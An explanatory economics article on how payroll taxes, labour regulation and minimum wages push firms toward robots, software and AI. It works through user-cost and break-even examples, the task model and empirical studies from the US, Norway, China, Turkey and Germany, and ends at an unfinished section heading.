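# How labour regulation and payroll costs tilt firms toward automation

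## What a worker and a machine cost an employer

Labour regulation and payroll costs raise what an employer pays for human work, which affects whether it uses machines or software instead. Governments set minimum wages, tax payrolls, restrict dismissals, enforce safety rules and hold employers liable for injuries. Many of them tax machines and software lightly. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxes labour at an effective rate of more than 28.5% and equipment and software at about 5%, according to Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020).

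Few dispute that labour regulation and payroll costs can tip some firms toward a machine. There is much less agreement on how many firms switch, how quickly, and whether governments should respond by taxing robots or the use of AI. All of this depends on how firms compare the yearly cost of a worker with that of a machine, or at least act as if they do, when they consider replacing the worker. Both figures are harder to find than they sound.

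### The full labour cost

Private employers in the United States spent an average of $46.89 per hour worked in June 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation Summary* (2026). Wages made up 70% of that and benefits the other 30%. Employers choose to offer many of these benefits, such as pensions. The benefits that the law requires made up 7.0% of the total cost for full-time workers and 9.1% for part-time workers.

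Most of the compulsory part is payroll tax, a tax or social security contribution on wages. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Payroll Taxes*, American employers pay 7.65% of wages toward Social Security (public pensions) and Medicare (health insurance, mainly for older people), plus a federal unemployment tax on the first $7,000 of each worker's pay. Workers pay another 7.65%, which brings the combined rate for most earners to 15.3% (Durante 2026, *The Federal Payroll Tax*).

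Employers also pay for injury insurance, which in the United States is called workers' compensation. In an earlier release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put its average cost in private industry at $0.43 an hour, or 1.0% of total compensation. That average covers workplaces as different as offices and building sites. The Bureau will drop the item from its figures for December 2026 onward, which will make this cost harder to track.

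A firm that hires someone also takes on some chance of having to dismiss them, and the expected cost is that chance multiplied by the cost of a dismissal. If the chance is 10% a year and a dismissal costs $5,000, the worker's expected cost rises by $500 a year. In the United States, employers pay part of this cost through tax. States charge a higher unemployment insurance rate to employers whose former workers have claimed benefits, up to a legal maximum (Guo 2023, *Payroll Tax Incidence*). Dismissal costs make a new hire more expensive, which favours buying a machine instead, but they also make it more expensive to replace a current worker with a machine.

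Employers also spend time on compliance, including payroll filings, safety training and record-keeping. A survey of wages and benefits omits the hours managers spend on these tasks, and those hours probably matter most in small firms with no personnel department. The full labour cost is the sum of all these items.

### Who ends up paying a payroll tax

A payroll tax may lower the wage, so adding the tax to the old wage can overstate what a worker costs the employer. Suppose a worker costs a firm $100 a day and the government introduces a tax of $5 a day on the employer. If the wage then falls to $95, the firm still pays $100, and a machine is no more attractive than before. Economists call the question of who bears a tax its incidence, and the answer largely determines whether a payroll tax encourages automation.

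In the textbook account, workers bear most of an employer payroll tax. Firms can adjust how many people they employ more easily than people can adjust whether they work, and the less flexible side bears more of the tax. Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), reasons similarly. *Will Workers Pay The Employer National Insurance Contributions Rise?* (Iraizoz, 2024) reports that when the government announced an increase in employer National Insurance, the British payroll tax, in October 2024, the OBR expected workers to bear about 60% of the increase at first and 76% in the medium term. Because firms rarely cut pay in cash terms, labour can stay more expensive for some years, and a machine that a firm buys in those years will still be there when wages have adjusted.

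*Tax Incidence Anomalies* (Benzarti, 2024) reviews a growing number of studies that contradict the textbook account. In *Taxing Labor*, Ku, Schönberg and Schreiner (2026) compared two groups of Norwegian firms before and after a 2004 reform that was due to raise payroll tax rates by 5.8 percentage points more in one group than in the other. Wages followed similar paths in the two groups, but employment in the firms facing the larger increase fell by about 6% relative to the others. Guo studied American employers with a history of layoffs in states that raised unemployment insurance taxes after the 2008 recession. Earnings barely responded, but each extra $100 of tax per worker reduced employment growth by 0.43 percentage points over a year, because firms hired less.

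Both studies cover taxes that hit some firms and spared others. A firm that cuts pay alone risks losing staff to competitors, so wages may well adjust less than they would under a tax on all firms. The link between contributions and benefits is another reason for caution about generalising. In *Does Tax-Benefit Linkage Matter for the Incidence of Payroll Taxes?*, Bozio, Breda and colleagues studied six large French reforms and found that workers bore the whole cost when contributions were strongly and visibly linked to their own future benefits. Without that link, employers passed little of the cost on to workers. Norway fits the pattern, since benefits there do not depend on the employer's contribution rate. A payroll tax that improves the worker's own pension is partly a form of pay, so it should push firms toward machines less than one that does not affect the worker's benefits.

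An employer cannot legally offset a higher payroll tax by cutting the pay of someone already on the minimum wage. In April 2025 the British government raised the adult minimum wage by 6.7%, raised the employer National Insurance rate from 13.8% to 15%, and cut the annual earnings at which employers start paying it from £9,100 to £5,000. Cominetti and Thwaites (2025), in *Minimum wage, maximum pressure*, calculated that the tax change alone added 6.2% to the cost of employing someone earning £10,000 a year and 2.0% for someone earning £50,000. Together, the tax and minimum wage changes made a part-time minimum-wage worker 14.2% more expensive to employ, the largest rise since the minimum wage began in 1999. In *Combined impact of minimum wage and tax increases may reduce opportunities* (2025), the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, expected the changes to encourage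 self-checkouts and tablet ordering, among other responses, but did not measure their adoption.

### The yearly cost of a machine

A firm buys a machine once and uses it for years, so the purchase price does not compare directly with a wage. Economists convert it into a yearly figure, the user cost of capital:

**user cost = price × (interest + depreciation) × (1 − *tz*) / (1 − *t*)**

Price is what the firm pays for the machine. Interest is the yearly return that lenders and owners require on the money tied up in it, as a fraction of the price. Depreciation is the fraction of its value the machine loses each year through wear and obsolescence. *t* is the tax rate on profits, and *z* is the present value of the tax deductions the firm gets for each dollar it invests.

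Suppose a firm may deduct a $1 investment in five equal parts, 20 cents at the end of each year. At 8% interest, those deductions are worth about 80 cents today, so *z* is 0.80. With a profit tax of 21%, the American federal rate, the tax term (1 − *tz*)/(1 − *t*) is about 1.05, so the tax system adds roughly 5% to the cost of the machine. If the firm may deduct the full dollar at once (full expensing), *z* is 1 and the tax term is exactly 1, because the top and bottom of the fraction are both 1 − *t*. In effect, the government pays for a share *t* of the machine and later takes the same share of what it earns.

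Firms deduct wages in the year they pay them. Full expensing lets them deduct the full cost of a machine immediately too, so the profit tax treats a worker and a machine alike. The payroll tax still applies only to the worker.

Congress made full expensing of equipment permanent in 2025. Chodorow-Reich (2026), in *The Neoclassical Theory of Firm Investment and Taxes*, estimates that going from no immediate deduction to a full one changes the tax term by roughly 2.5 percentage points. That is about half the effect in the example above, partly because ordinary American depreciation schedules already allow larger deductions in the early years. The formula leaves out the deduction for interest payments, which makes machines bought with debt a little cheaper still. Chodorow-Reich calculates that the interest deduction lowers the average user cost of corporate equipment from 18.9% of the price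 to 18.4%.

### A break-even price

A worker paid $17 an hour for 2,080 hours a year earns $35,360. Employer payroll tax at 7.65% and injury insurance at an assumed 2% bring the employer's total to about $38,770. Assuming 8% interest, 15% depreciation and full expensing, each dollar spent on a machine costs 23 cents a year. A machine that does the worker's whole job therefore pays if its price is below $38,770 divided by 0.23, or about $168,600.

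| Case | Labour cost per year | Break-even price of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $38,770 | $168,600 |
| Wage 10% higher | $42,650 | $185,400 |
| No employer payroll tax, wage unchanged | $36,070 | $156,800 |
| No expensing (*z* = 0.80, *t* = 21%) | $38,770 | $160,100 |
| Interest at 5% | $38,770 | $193,900 |

Every extra dollar of yearly labour cost adds about $4.35 to the most the firm can afford to pay for the machine, so fairly small changes in pay or tax move that limit by thousands of dollars. But a three-percentage-point fall in interest rates raises it more than a 10% wage rise does, which makes it harder to work out why a firm automated in a particular year.

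The payroll tax row depends on how much of the tax cut employers keep. If competition for workers turned the whole cut into higher pay, the limit would stay at $168,600.

None of these changes matters for a machine that costs $100,000, which was worth buying anyway, or for one that costs $300,000. The 10% wage rise changes the decision only for machines priced between $168,600 and $185,400. How many jobs have a machine in that gap is an empirical question, and the formula cannot answer it. (The task model, in which firms assign each task to labour or capital, whichever does it more cheaply, applies the same comparison to pieces of a job.)

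The example also favours the machine by assuming it needs no power, repairs or supervision. If those cost $5,000 a year, the limit drops to about $146,800, a bigger change than the wage rise caused. But a machine that runs two shifts may replace two workers, which would double the limit.

### Robots, software and AI by use

The formula fits an industrial robot best because the firm pays up front, the robot wears out, and the firm gets back only the resale value if it changes its mind. Interest rates and depreciation rules affect the robot's cost a good deal.

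Software is harder to classify as an investment than a robot is. A firm that buys a licence outright, or pays programmers to write a program, has made an investment much like a robot, although software goes out of date rather than wearing out. But much of the expense often lies in reorganising work around the new program, and that cost is mostly staff time. A monthly subscription is a running cost, which the firm deducts as it pays.

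Paying for AI by use goes furthest in that direction. The customer owns nothing and pays for each token, a small unit of text or data that the model processes or produces. The employer then compares two running costs, the worker's $38,770 a year (about $18.64 an hour) and the AI bill plus the time someone spends checking the output. Expensing rules have little direct effect on the customer. They affect the company that owns the data centre, and they affect the customer only to the extent that this company passes its costs on in its prices. A firm can also cancel the AI service the next month if labour becomes cheaper again, which is harder to do with a robot. There is no good reason to assume that findings about robots apply unchanged to AI.

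### How researchers look for an effect

A simple correlation can have the wrong sign because firms do not automate at random. In *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2023) found that French firms with booming sales both bought robots and hired people, so robots and jobs rose together. When the researchers isolated exposure to automation that did not come from demand, it led to job losses. Comparisons across countries have the same problem on a larger scale. A country with high wages and strict labour law may also have an ageing population and a big car industry. A few dozen countries are too few to separate these influences, so such correlations can do little more than suggest a pattern worth testing.

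Difference-in-differences is a better method, in which researchers compare the change in a group affected by a reform with the change in a similar unaffected group, as Ku and colleagues did in Norway. Researchers must assume that the two groups would have followed parallel paths without the reform, which they can check only for the years before it. They must also assume that the reform didn't affect the comparison group. If taxed firms lose orders to untaxed rivals and the rivals expand, for example, the gap between them overstates the effect of the tax. Dai and Qiu test both assumptions in *Minimum Wage Hikes and Technology Adoption*.

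Even a clean comparison between firms is weak evidence about a whole economy, because it cancels out anything that affects every firm at once. On Chodorow-Reich's estimates, a 1% fall in the user cost of capital for a single firm raises its capital by around 3% or more in the long run. The same fall for all firms raises total capital by between 0.65% and 1.7%, because they compete for the same workers.

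Comparison across a state border is related to difference-in-differences. Dube, Lester and Reich (2010), in *Minimum Wage Effects Across State Borders*, compared every pair of neighbouring American counties on opposite sides of a state line, reasoning that neighbours share a local economy but not a minimum wage. They found no job losses in restaurants and other low-wage sectors, and showed that methods which ignored local conditions tended to find job losses that had not occurred. Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, apply this method to factories that import robots. The method's weakness is that customers and workers can cross the border, and a chain may install the same equipment on both sides.

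Simulation is the main way to estimate the effects of a reform that no government has tried. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo built a model of the American economy and calculated what would happen if tax rates on labour and capital changed. Their result can only be as reliable as their assumptions about how easily machines replace people, and reasonable economists make quite different assumptions about this.

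Surveys of what firms bought and why can reveal changes that no tax register records, such as a reorganised warehouse or a new scheduling program. But a manager's account of why the firm automated is weak evidence about what it would have done at a lower wage. Ku and colleagues combined survey answers on labour-saving innovation with customs records of imported machine tools, conveyors and similar equipment. Customs records do not depend on a manager's memory, but they omit all domestically built machines and nearly all software, so an employer that automated its office would not appear in them.

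## What economic theory predicts when labour becomes dearer

A break-even price compares a machine with a whole worker, but few machines take over a whole job. A warehouse scanner does the counting, for example, but people still do the lifting. Economists therefore use the task model, which *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2024) traces to Joseph Zeira's 1998 work.

### The cutoff between workers and machines

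Ku and colleagues use a simple version of the model. Production requires many tasks, numbered from 0 to 1 and ordered by how much better people are at them than machines. For task *x*, one hour of labour replaces *ψ*(*x*) machine hours, a number that rises with *x*. An hour of labour costs *c*, the wage plus payroll tax, and an hour of machine time costs *r*.

A firm gives each task to whichever does it more cheaply. It uses machines at the start of the list and people at the end, and it switches at the cutoff task *θ*, where both cost the same:

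***ψ*(*θ*) = *c* / *r***

Suppose labour costs $30 an hour and a machine costs $20. The cutoff is then the task at which a worker does 1.5 times as much per hour as the machine. If labour rises to $33, the cutoff moves up to the task at which the worker does 1.65 times as much, and machines take over the tasks in between.

How many tasks that is depends on how steeply workers' advantage rises. If there are 100 tasks and each gives workers a 1% bigger advantage than the one before, about ten tasks change hands. If each step adds 10%, only one does. Ku and colleagues' equation for the cutoff expresses the same idea:

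**d*θ* / d log *c* = *ψ*(*θ*) / [*s* × *ψ*′(*θ*)]**

The left side is the change in the automated share of tasks for a small proportional rise in labour cost. On the right, *ψ*′ is the slope of workers' advantage, and *s* is capital's share of total cost. The right side is always positive, so higher labour costs lead to more automation. The effect is largest where workers and machines are about equally cost-effective in many tasks.

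Capital's share, *s*, appears because the model describes a whole competitive economy with a limited supply of capital. When labour becomes dearer, the owners of machines have to accept a lower return, so *r* falls while *c* rises. If *s* is one half, a 1% rise in labour cost makes labour about 2% dearer relative to machines. A single firm that buys machines at the going price does not benefit from a fall in *r*, so *s* does not appear in its equation.

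### How the loss of jobs divides in two

Dearer labour reduces employment even if no task changes hands, because firms shift toward goods and activities that already rely on machines. Automation adds to that loss. Ku and colleagues separate the two:

**d log *L* / d log *c* = −[*δ* + (1 − *s*)*γ*] / *s* − (*m* / *s*) × d*θ* / d log *c***

*L* is employment. The term in square brackets covers ordinary substitution. In it, *δ* is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour with the assignment of tasks held fixed, and *γ* measures how strongly the supply of capital responds to its return. The rest of the equation is the loss from added automation, where *m* is the share of labour's remaining work, per unit of the task list, at the cutoff.

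Take an invented economy in which machines do 20% of tasks and account for half of all costs. Let *δ* be 0.5, let the supply of capital be fixed, and let workers' advantage rise by 10% with each further hundredth of the list. People are slow at the tasks near the cutoff, so those tasks absorb a lot of hours: one hundredth of the list holds about 5% of all labour time. A 1% rise in labour cost moves the cutoff from 20% to about 20.2%, with these results:

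| Effect of a 1% rise in labour cost | If no task changes hands | From added automation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | −1.0% | −2.0% | −3.0% |
| Output per worker | +0.5% | +1.0% | +1.5% |
| Labour share | +0.5% | −1.0% | −0.5% |

Two-thirds of the job loss comes from a cutoff that moved by a fifth of a percentage point. The effects are large partly because the price of machines also falls. For a single firm that pays the going price for machines, the changes in output per worker and the labour share are about half as big. Employment falls by about 0.75% if the firm's output stays the same, and by more if it loses sales.

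The one-firm version is better for interpreting studies of individual firms. Output per worker at the Norwegian firms rose by about as much as employment fell. The economy-wide equations cannot produce that pattern, because in them employment always falls by more than output per worker rises.

### Why the labour share can fall

If technology is fixed, making labour dearer usually doesn't reduce the share of income that goes to labour. Suppose a firm spends $60 on labour and $40 on capital, and labour becomes 10% dearer. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the firm uses only about 5% more capital per worker. The price of labour has risen by more than its relative quantity has fallen, so labour's share rises from 60% to about 61%.

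If the firm also automates some tasks and so ends up with 15% more capital per worker, labour's share drops to about 59%. The difference arises because the elasticity is *δ* while the allocation of tasks is fixed and higher once the cutoff can move, as Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo explain in their Brookings paper. Labour's share falls if this full elasticity is above one, and in the invented economy it is about 1.5.

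Ku and colleagues cite two literature reviews that give plausible ranges for the elasticity, one from 0.45 to 0.87 and the other from 0.3 to 0.5. They treat these as estimates of *δ*, which leaves room for automation to push the full elasticity above one. But if the underlying studies ran long enough for firms to automate, the estimates already include the effect of the moving cutoff. The full elasticity would then be below one, and the labour share should rise after all.

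The conflict may arise from differences in the time span studied. In *The Macroeconomic Dynamics of Labor Market Policies*, Hurst, Kehoe and colleagues (2025) build a model in which substitution is low in the short run and high in the long run, especially between workers of different skill. They assume that capital is "putty-clay", meaning that a firm can choose any mix of workers and equipment before it installs the equipment but can hardly change the mix afterwards. If so, a study that covers two or three years would mostly pick up the low figure.

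### Firm size, credit and lost sales

To automate a task, a firm has to buy a whole machine, redesign the work around it and train people, whereas in the cutoff equation it can automate in tiny steps. Much of the cost is the same whether the firm makes a thousand units or a million. Suppose automating a task has fixed costs of $100,000 a year and saves $2 per unit. It pays for firms that make more than 50,000 units a year. If higher labour costs raise the saving to $2.50, the threshold falls to 40,000. Firms that make between 40,000 and 50,000 units then automate, while a firm that makes 10,000 pays the higher wage bill or hires fewer people.

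Scale may also affect which tasks firms automate. *Automation and Polarization* (Acemoglu and Loebbing, 2026) describes a model by other economists in which machines are indivisible. In that model, small firms automate tasks of medium complexity, and only large firms find it worthwhile to automate the simplest.

Higher labour costs also leave a firm with less money to invest. A five-percentage-point rise in payroll tax costs a firm with a $2 million payroll $100,000 a year. If the firm cannot borrow, it may not buy a machine that it otherwise would have. Research and development (R&D) is particularly vulnerable to cuts, because firms tend to fund it from their own cash and can reduce it quickly. Ku and colleagues offer this as one explanation for why medium-sized Norwegian firms cut R&D when large ones increased it. They cannot separate it from the fixed-cost explanation, because smaller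 firms are more likely to face both problems.

Higher labour costs can also reduce a firm's sales, and with them its need for machinery. If labour makes up 60% of costs, a 10% rise in its price adds 6% to the cost of the product. Suppose the firm raises its price to match, and its sales fall by 12%. Even if it automates more of its work and uses 9% more machinery per unit, it needs about 4% less machinery in total.

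Something similar happens in the economy-wide model, where the return on capital falls, so the total amount of capital never rises and firms spread it over more tasks. Acemoglu and Loebbing simulated a $16 minimum wage in the United States and found that it lowered employment and output enough to reduce demand for every task, including those done by the best-paid workers, whose wages fell. A drop in total investment after a wage rise is therefore weak evidence against automation. Machinery per worker or per unit of output is a better measure, though machinery per worker also rises when a firm simply dismisses people.

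### Employers that set wages

So far we have assumed that a firm can hire as many people as it wants at the going wage. An employer with few local competitors has to raise its offer to attract more people, and if it pays everyone the same, each new hire also raises the pay of existing staff. Say a factory employs 100 people at $17 an hour and must offer $17.10 to attract one more. That extra worker costs $17.10 plus ten cents for each of the other hundred, or $27.10 an hour. A machine that does the same work for $22 an hour is therefore cheaper than the extra worker, even though the wage is only $17.10.

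Azar, Chugunova and colleagues (2023), in *Monopsony and Automation*, add employers' power to set wages to the task model by replacing the wage in the cutoff condition with *w*(1 + 1/*ε*). Here *ε* is the percentage rise in the number of willing workers when the firm raises its wage by 1%. The less workers respond to wages, the more an extra worker costs and the more the firm automates.

A minimum wage can discourage automation here, contrary to the usual prediction. If the law sets a floor of $18, the factory has to pay everyone $18, so one more worker costs $18, as long as people are willing to work for that. The wage bill rises, but the cost of an extra worker falls from $27.10 to $18, so the $22 machine is no longer worthwhile. A minimum wage above $22 would make it worthwhile again. A payroll tax does not discourage automation in this way, because it adds to the cost of the next worker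 as well as the existing ones.

The argument assumes that an employer pays all its workers the same. An employer that can offer a new hire more without raising anyone else's pay has no reason to avoid hiring, and its low wages make machines less attractive. The evidence from Azar and colleagues is also only indirect, because they had no figures on robot purchases by area. Across 722 American commuting zones (areas where people both live and work), greater exposure to industrial robots reduced employment about 60% more where employers were fairly concentrated than where they were not. Employers in the concentrated areas may have bought more robots, or displaced workers there may have had fewer other places to work.

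### Machines that replace low-wage workers and machines that need them

A minimum wage raises the cost of only some workers, so it can change which tasks firms automate. In Acemoglu and Loebbing's model, workers differ in skill and tasks differ in complexity. When pay at the bottom is low, firms automate tasks of middling complexity, because the simplest tasks are already cheap to do by hand. A high enough minimum wage makes the simplest tasks more expensive to do by hand, so employers stop hiring the least skilled workers and, under the model's conditions, automate those tasks too. A shortage of low-skilled workers that raises their pay has a similar effect.

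That reasoning assumes machines replace low-wage workers, but some machines depend on them. Downey (2015) argues in *Partial Automation* that much office and factory technology simplifies a middle-wage job without eliminating it, so that someone with less training can do it. For example, developing photographs once required a darkroom and some knowledge of chemistry, while digital processing is relatively simple.

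Suppose a skilled clerk costs $30 an hour, and software at $5 an hour lets someone on a $15 minimum wage do the same work. The firm saves $10 an hour by adopting the software. If the minimum wage rises to $18, the saving shrinks to $7, and some firms will keep the clerk. The same increase adds $3 an hour to the saving from a kiosk that replaces the minimum-wage worker entirely.

Downey tested the idea by comparing American industries in which low-wage workers could make good use of computers with industries in which they could not, across states with different minimum wages. He estimated that a $1 lower minimum wage raises technology use in the average industry by 30% through this channel alone. He used the employment of IT workers as a rough proxy for technology use. His comparison also removes anything that affects all industries in a state equally, so it cannot give the net effect of a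 minimum wage on technology. The estimate still suggests that the counter-effect is too large to dismiss, at least for office computing, though it should hardly matter for a robot that runs unattended.

### Why a temporary cost can have lasting effects

The cutoff equation also works in reverse. If labour becomes cheap again, *θ* moves back and people regain the tasks they lost. The effects last only if a firm can't recover what it paid for a machine, a condition that is not part of the equation.

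A machine that replaces the worker who costs $38,770 a year pays if its price is below $168,600, so one priced at $175,000 is slightly too expensive. A 10% wage rise lifts the limit to $185,400, and the firm buys the machine. If the wage then returns to its old level, the firm still keeps the machine. At 23 cents a year per dollar of value, a machine it could resell for $80,000 costs $18,400 a year to keep. The firm would switch back only if a worker cost less than that, which would require wages to fall by more than half.

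When the machine wears out, though, the firm faces the full price again, and at $175,000 it would return to the worker. The effect outlasts the machine only if something else has changed. The price of a replacement may have dropped, and here a fall of 4% would be enough. The firm may not have to pay again for the R&D and the new layout. Or the people who knew how to do the job by hand may have left.

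A labour cost increase that employers believe to be permanent should have more effect than one with an end date, because a firm that knows a tax will last two years has little reason to buy a machine that takes eight years to pay off. Norway's government expected its payroll tax increase to be permanent, but it restored the old rates in 2007 after a European regulator unexpectedly decided to allow them again. A firm that pays for AI by use makes no upfront purchase, so any effect that lasted after labour costs fell again would have to come from how the firm had reorganised its work.

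The same delays make early evidence hard to interpret. *The Distributional Impact of the Minimum Wage*, which presents the model by Hurst and colleagues, argues that the short-run and long-run effects of such policies can differ greatly. Existing equipment still needs its operators after a wage rise, and the firm changes the mix only as it replaces that equipment. A study that finds no job losses after two years may therefore have ended before they occurred.

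### So-so automation and its offsets

Some automation raises output so much that workers gain from it elsewhere. So-so automation displaces workers but raises productivity little. When firms automate because labour has become more expensive, the automation is mostly so-so, because the tasks involved were cheaper to do with labour before its cost rose.

When the cost of labour rises from $30 to $33 an hour, a firm automates the tasks that previously cost up to 10% more by machine than by hand. It therefore saves less than 10% of the new labour cost on each task, and nothing on a task right at the new cutoff. But workers lose all the hours they spent on these tasks. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo make the general point that a small cost advantage can shift many tasks to machines while adding little to productivity.

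Automation that follows a technical breakthrough is different, because the first machine able to do a task that firms have long wanted to automate may save them a great deal. The Brookings paper notes this exception, which is a good reason not to judge automation in general by the kind that payroll taxes and minimum wages bring about.

Two effects can offset the loss of tasks to automation. The first is the productivity effect, in which cheaper production raises output and therefore demand for people in the remaining tasks. This effect is small when the cost saving is small. The second is the creation of new tasks for people, such as programming and maintaining the machines, which Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) call the reinstatement effect in *Automation and New Tasks*. They attribute the slower growth of American employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement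 and slower productivity growth.

New tasks seem to matter a lot for employment. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo compared 500 groups of American workers between 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12% relative to other groups and its hours per adult fell by 8.2%. When a group gained 10% in new tasks, its relative wages rose by 8.5% and its hours by 26%. These comparisons between groups omit any productivity gain that all groups shared.

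In the simple model, however, higher labour costs do not lead firms to create new tasks. If anything, they give firms less reason to create work for people. Ku and colleagues could not observe new tasks in Norway, but they judged the overall productivity gain too modest to make up for the jobs lost.

### Predictions to test

The theory gives studies of real reforms several things to look for:

- Firms whose labour costs rise should use more machinery per unit of output than similar firms. Their total spending on machinery could go either way.
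- Large firms with access to credit should account for most of the extra automation, while smaller firms mainly hire less.
- The labour share should fall in firms that automate and rise in firms that keep the same technology, provided that the elasticity with fixed tasks is below one.
- Minimum wages should speed up the automation of low-wage tasks and slow the spread of equipment that low-wage workers operate.
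- Where employers have wage-setting power, a moderate minimum wage should cause less automation than a payroll tax that raises the wage bill by the same amount.
- Machines should stay in use after a cost increase ends, especially if they have little resale value.
- Productivity should rise only slightly, once researchers account for the extra capital each worker uses.

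## What happened to automation after minimum wages rose

Minimum wages are a good way to test the theory because governments change them often, by known amounts, and in some places but not others. A rise makes low-paid workers more expensive without directly changing the price of machines. Economists have looked for the effect in robot imports, IT budgets, jobs that machines could take over, and the ordering kiosks at McDonald's. They mostly find that factories automate more after a rise, but the evidence for restaurants is much weaker than the news coverage suggests.

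### Robots in American factories

The largest American study, *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), follows about 240,000 manufacturing firms from 1992 to 2021. Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues linked customs records to confidential census data and counted a firm as a robot adopter once it began to import robots. They found that a 10% rise in the minimum wage increased adoption by roughly 8% relative to the average.

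The 8% increase is large compared with the usual rate of robot adoption, but it may still mean few additional adopters. If 2% of firms would have adopted robots anyway, an 8% increase brings the figure to 2.16%, which is 16 more firms in every 10,000. If only 0.5% would have done so, it's four more.

States with high minimum wages differ from other states in other ways too, so the researchers also compared firms in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border. The effect there was 8.4%, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*. If strong local economies had been driving both wages and robot purchases, the estimate should have been noticeably smaller. Each firm in the sample has only one location, so the results don't include chains that install the same equipment on both sides of the border. This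 comparison can't rule out the effects of other state policies that changed at about the same time, such as a tax credit for machinery. The researchers did control for right-to-work laws, which limit unions' power to collect fees.

The effect is surprisingly big. Many factory workers already earn more than the minimum wage, so a 10% increase in it adds much less than 10% to a factory's labour costs. If average pay rises by 1%, the break-even price of a machine that replaces one worker rises from $168,600 to about $170,300. If a change that small increased adoption by 8%, many firms must already have been very close to buying robots.

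Wages above the minimum may rise too. *Wages, Minimum Wages, and Price Pass-Through* (Ashenfelter and Jurajda, 2021) found that pay for basic crew at McDonald's rose by about 0.7% for each 1% rise in the minimum wage, and by just as much in restaurants already paying at least the new minimum. If factories behave similarly, their costs rise by more than the number of minimum-wage workers would suggest. Firms may also expect one increase to be followed by others, which would matter because a robot lasts for years. Either explanation would make the 8% figure more believable, but there is little direct evidence from factories for either.

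Import records omit American-made robots and Japanese robots that factories buy from an American dealer, because the dealer is the importer. These gaps lower the measured rate of adoption, but they hardly affect the relative increase as long as they are equally common on both sides of a border. But a state with more robot dealers would look less automated than it is. Asking factories directly avoids this problem. *The Characteristics and Geographic Distribution of Robot Hubs in U.S. Manufacturing Establishments* (Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues, 2023) uses a government survey of manufacturers to study where factories invest in robots.

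The focus on single-location firms also leaves out big manufacturers with many plants, which in theory should respond most. The thirty-year average may also be too low for the present. Adoption sped up toward the end of the period, and the researchers worry that this makes their averages misleading, according to econlife (2026). Robots improved over those decades, perhaps partly because minimum wages encourage automation patents, as a Cato Institute summary suggests.

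### China, Turkey and Germany

Evidence from China suggests that minimum wages have a larger effect on automation as robots become a realistic option. *Labor costs and the adoption of robots in China* (2021) compares neighbouring cities on opposite sides of provincial borders, where minimum wages differ. Higher minimum wages had a negligible effect on robot imports from 2004 to 2007 and a much larger one from 2008 to 2012.

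One explanation is the break-even price. Suppose a Chinese factory worker cost $3,000 a year, and a machine cost 23 cents a year for each dollar of its purchase price. A machine that did the worker's job would break even at about $13,000, and a 10% wage rise would add only $1,300 to that. Hardly any robots would have been priced within that $1,300 range. As wages rose and robots improved, more firms came close to the point where a wage rise could change whether they automated.

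*The cause and consequence of robot adoption in China* (Freeman, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period, 2001 to 2012, and also finds that minimum wages increased adoption. China imported more than 80% of its robots in those years, so import records are a better measure of adoption there than in a country that makes most of its own. An earlier version of the paper (Freeman, 2020) reports larger effects in big firms and in industries that rely on routine work or use a lot of labour, much as the task model predicts.

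In the same paper, one robot replaced about 15 workers on average, yet firms that used robots employed more people. The first number is how many workers it takes to match a robot's contribution to production. A firm can replace 15 people on one line and still hire 20 elsewhere if its sales grow. Some of these firms may have bought robots because their sales were already growing, as Bonfiglioli and colleagues found in France, and their rivals may have cut jobs. So the employment result is weak evidence on whether the wage rise reduced employment across the industry.

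Ownership also seems to affect how firms respond. Lichtenberg reports that the response in China was stronger in private firms and in more productive ones. Ashenfelter and Jurajda cite a separate study of China in which private firms shifted faster from labour to capital after minimum wage rises. State-owned firms may be under less pressure to cut costs, or less free to cut jobs.

Turkey raised its national minimum wage by 33.5% in 2016, but robot use did not measurably change for the average firm. Medium and large firms did use more robots afterwards, according to Lichtenberg, particularly in industries with many blue-collar workers in routine jobs. Most small firms could not have justified an industrial robot before or after the rise, so including them pulls the average toward zero.

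Germany introduced a national minimum wage in 2015. Plants where many people did simple, routine manual work were the most likely to respond by adopting robots. This fits the theory, but these may also be the plants where robots work best anyway. Because the law covered the whole country, researchers have to compare plants it affected a lot with plants it barely affected, and assume that the first group wasn't already automating faster.

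### Computers and software

Most low-paid people don't work near industrial robots. In shops, restaurants and offices, automation is more likely to involve a new till or a scheduling program. Dai and Qiu therefore compared the IT budgets of business establishments in neighbouring counties across state borders, before and after large increases in a state's minimum wage.

After minimum wages rose, establishments increased their IT budgets by 0.51% of their earlier revenue, relative to establishments across the border. The average budget had been 2.29% of revenue, so this was a 22% increase, or about $10,000 a year for a business with $2 million in revenue. Dai and Qiu's dollar estimates range from $10,328 to $66,808 a year. They also found a slight fall in employment.

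The lower figure is about a quarter of the yearly cost of the $17-an-hour worker in the earlier example. Spending that much would pay for itself if it saved roughly eleven hours of work a week, which seems plausible for a business with a few dozen staff. Spending the higher figure would have to save the work of nearly two people.

An IT budget shows how much a business spent, though, not how it used the equipment. A restaurant might buy a scheduling program to send people home on quiet afternoons, which cuts labour costs but automates only the manager's task of scheduling. The money could also go on equipment that makes the remaining staff more productive, so not all of the 22% should count as automation.

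Downey found that a lower minimum wage encourages technology that low-wage workers can operate, which seems to conflict with Dai and Qiu's finding. But Downey's method could not estimate the net effect of a minimum wage, whereas Dai and Qiu measured the total change at each business. The most natural reading of the two together is that a higher minimum wage raises technology spending overall, but raises it less, or even lowers it, where the technology needs low-wage workers to run it.

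The studies also measured different things. Downey counted IT workers, but a restaurant that subscribes to ordering software can increase its IT spending without employing any. His measure therefore suits the office computing of past decades better than software rented by the month.

### Jobs that machines could do

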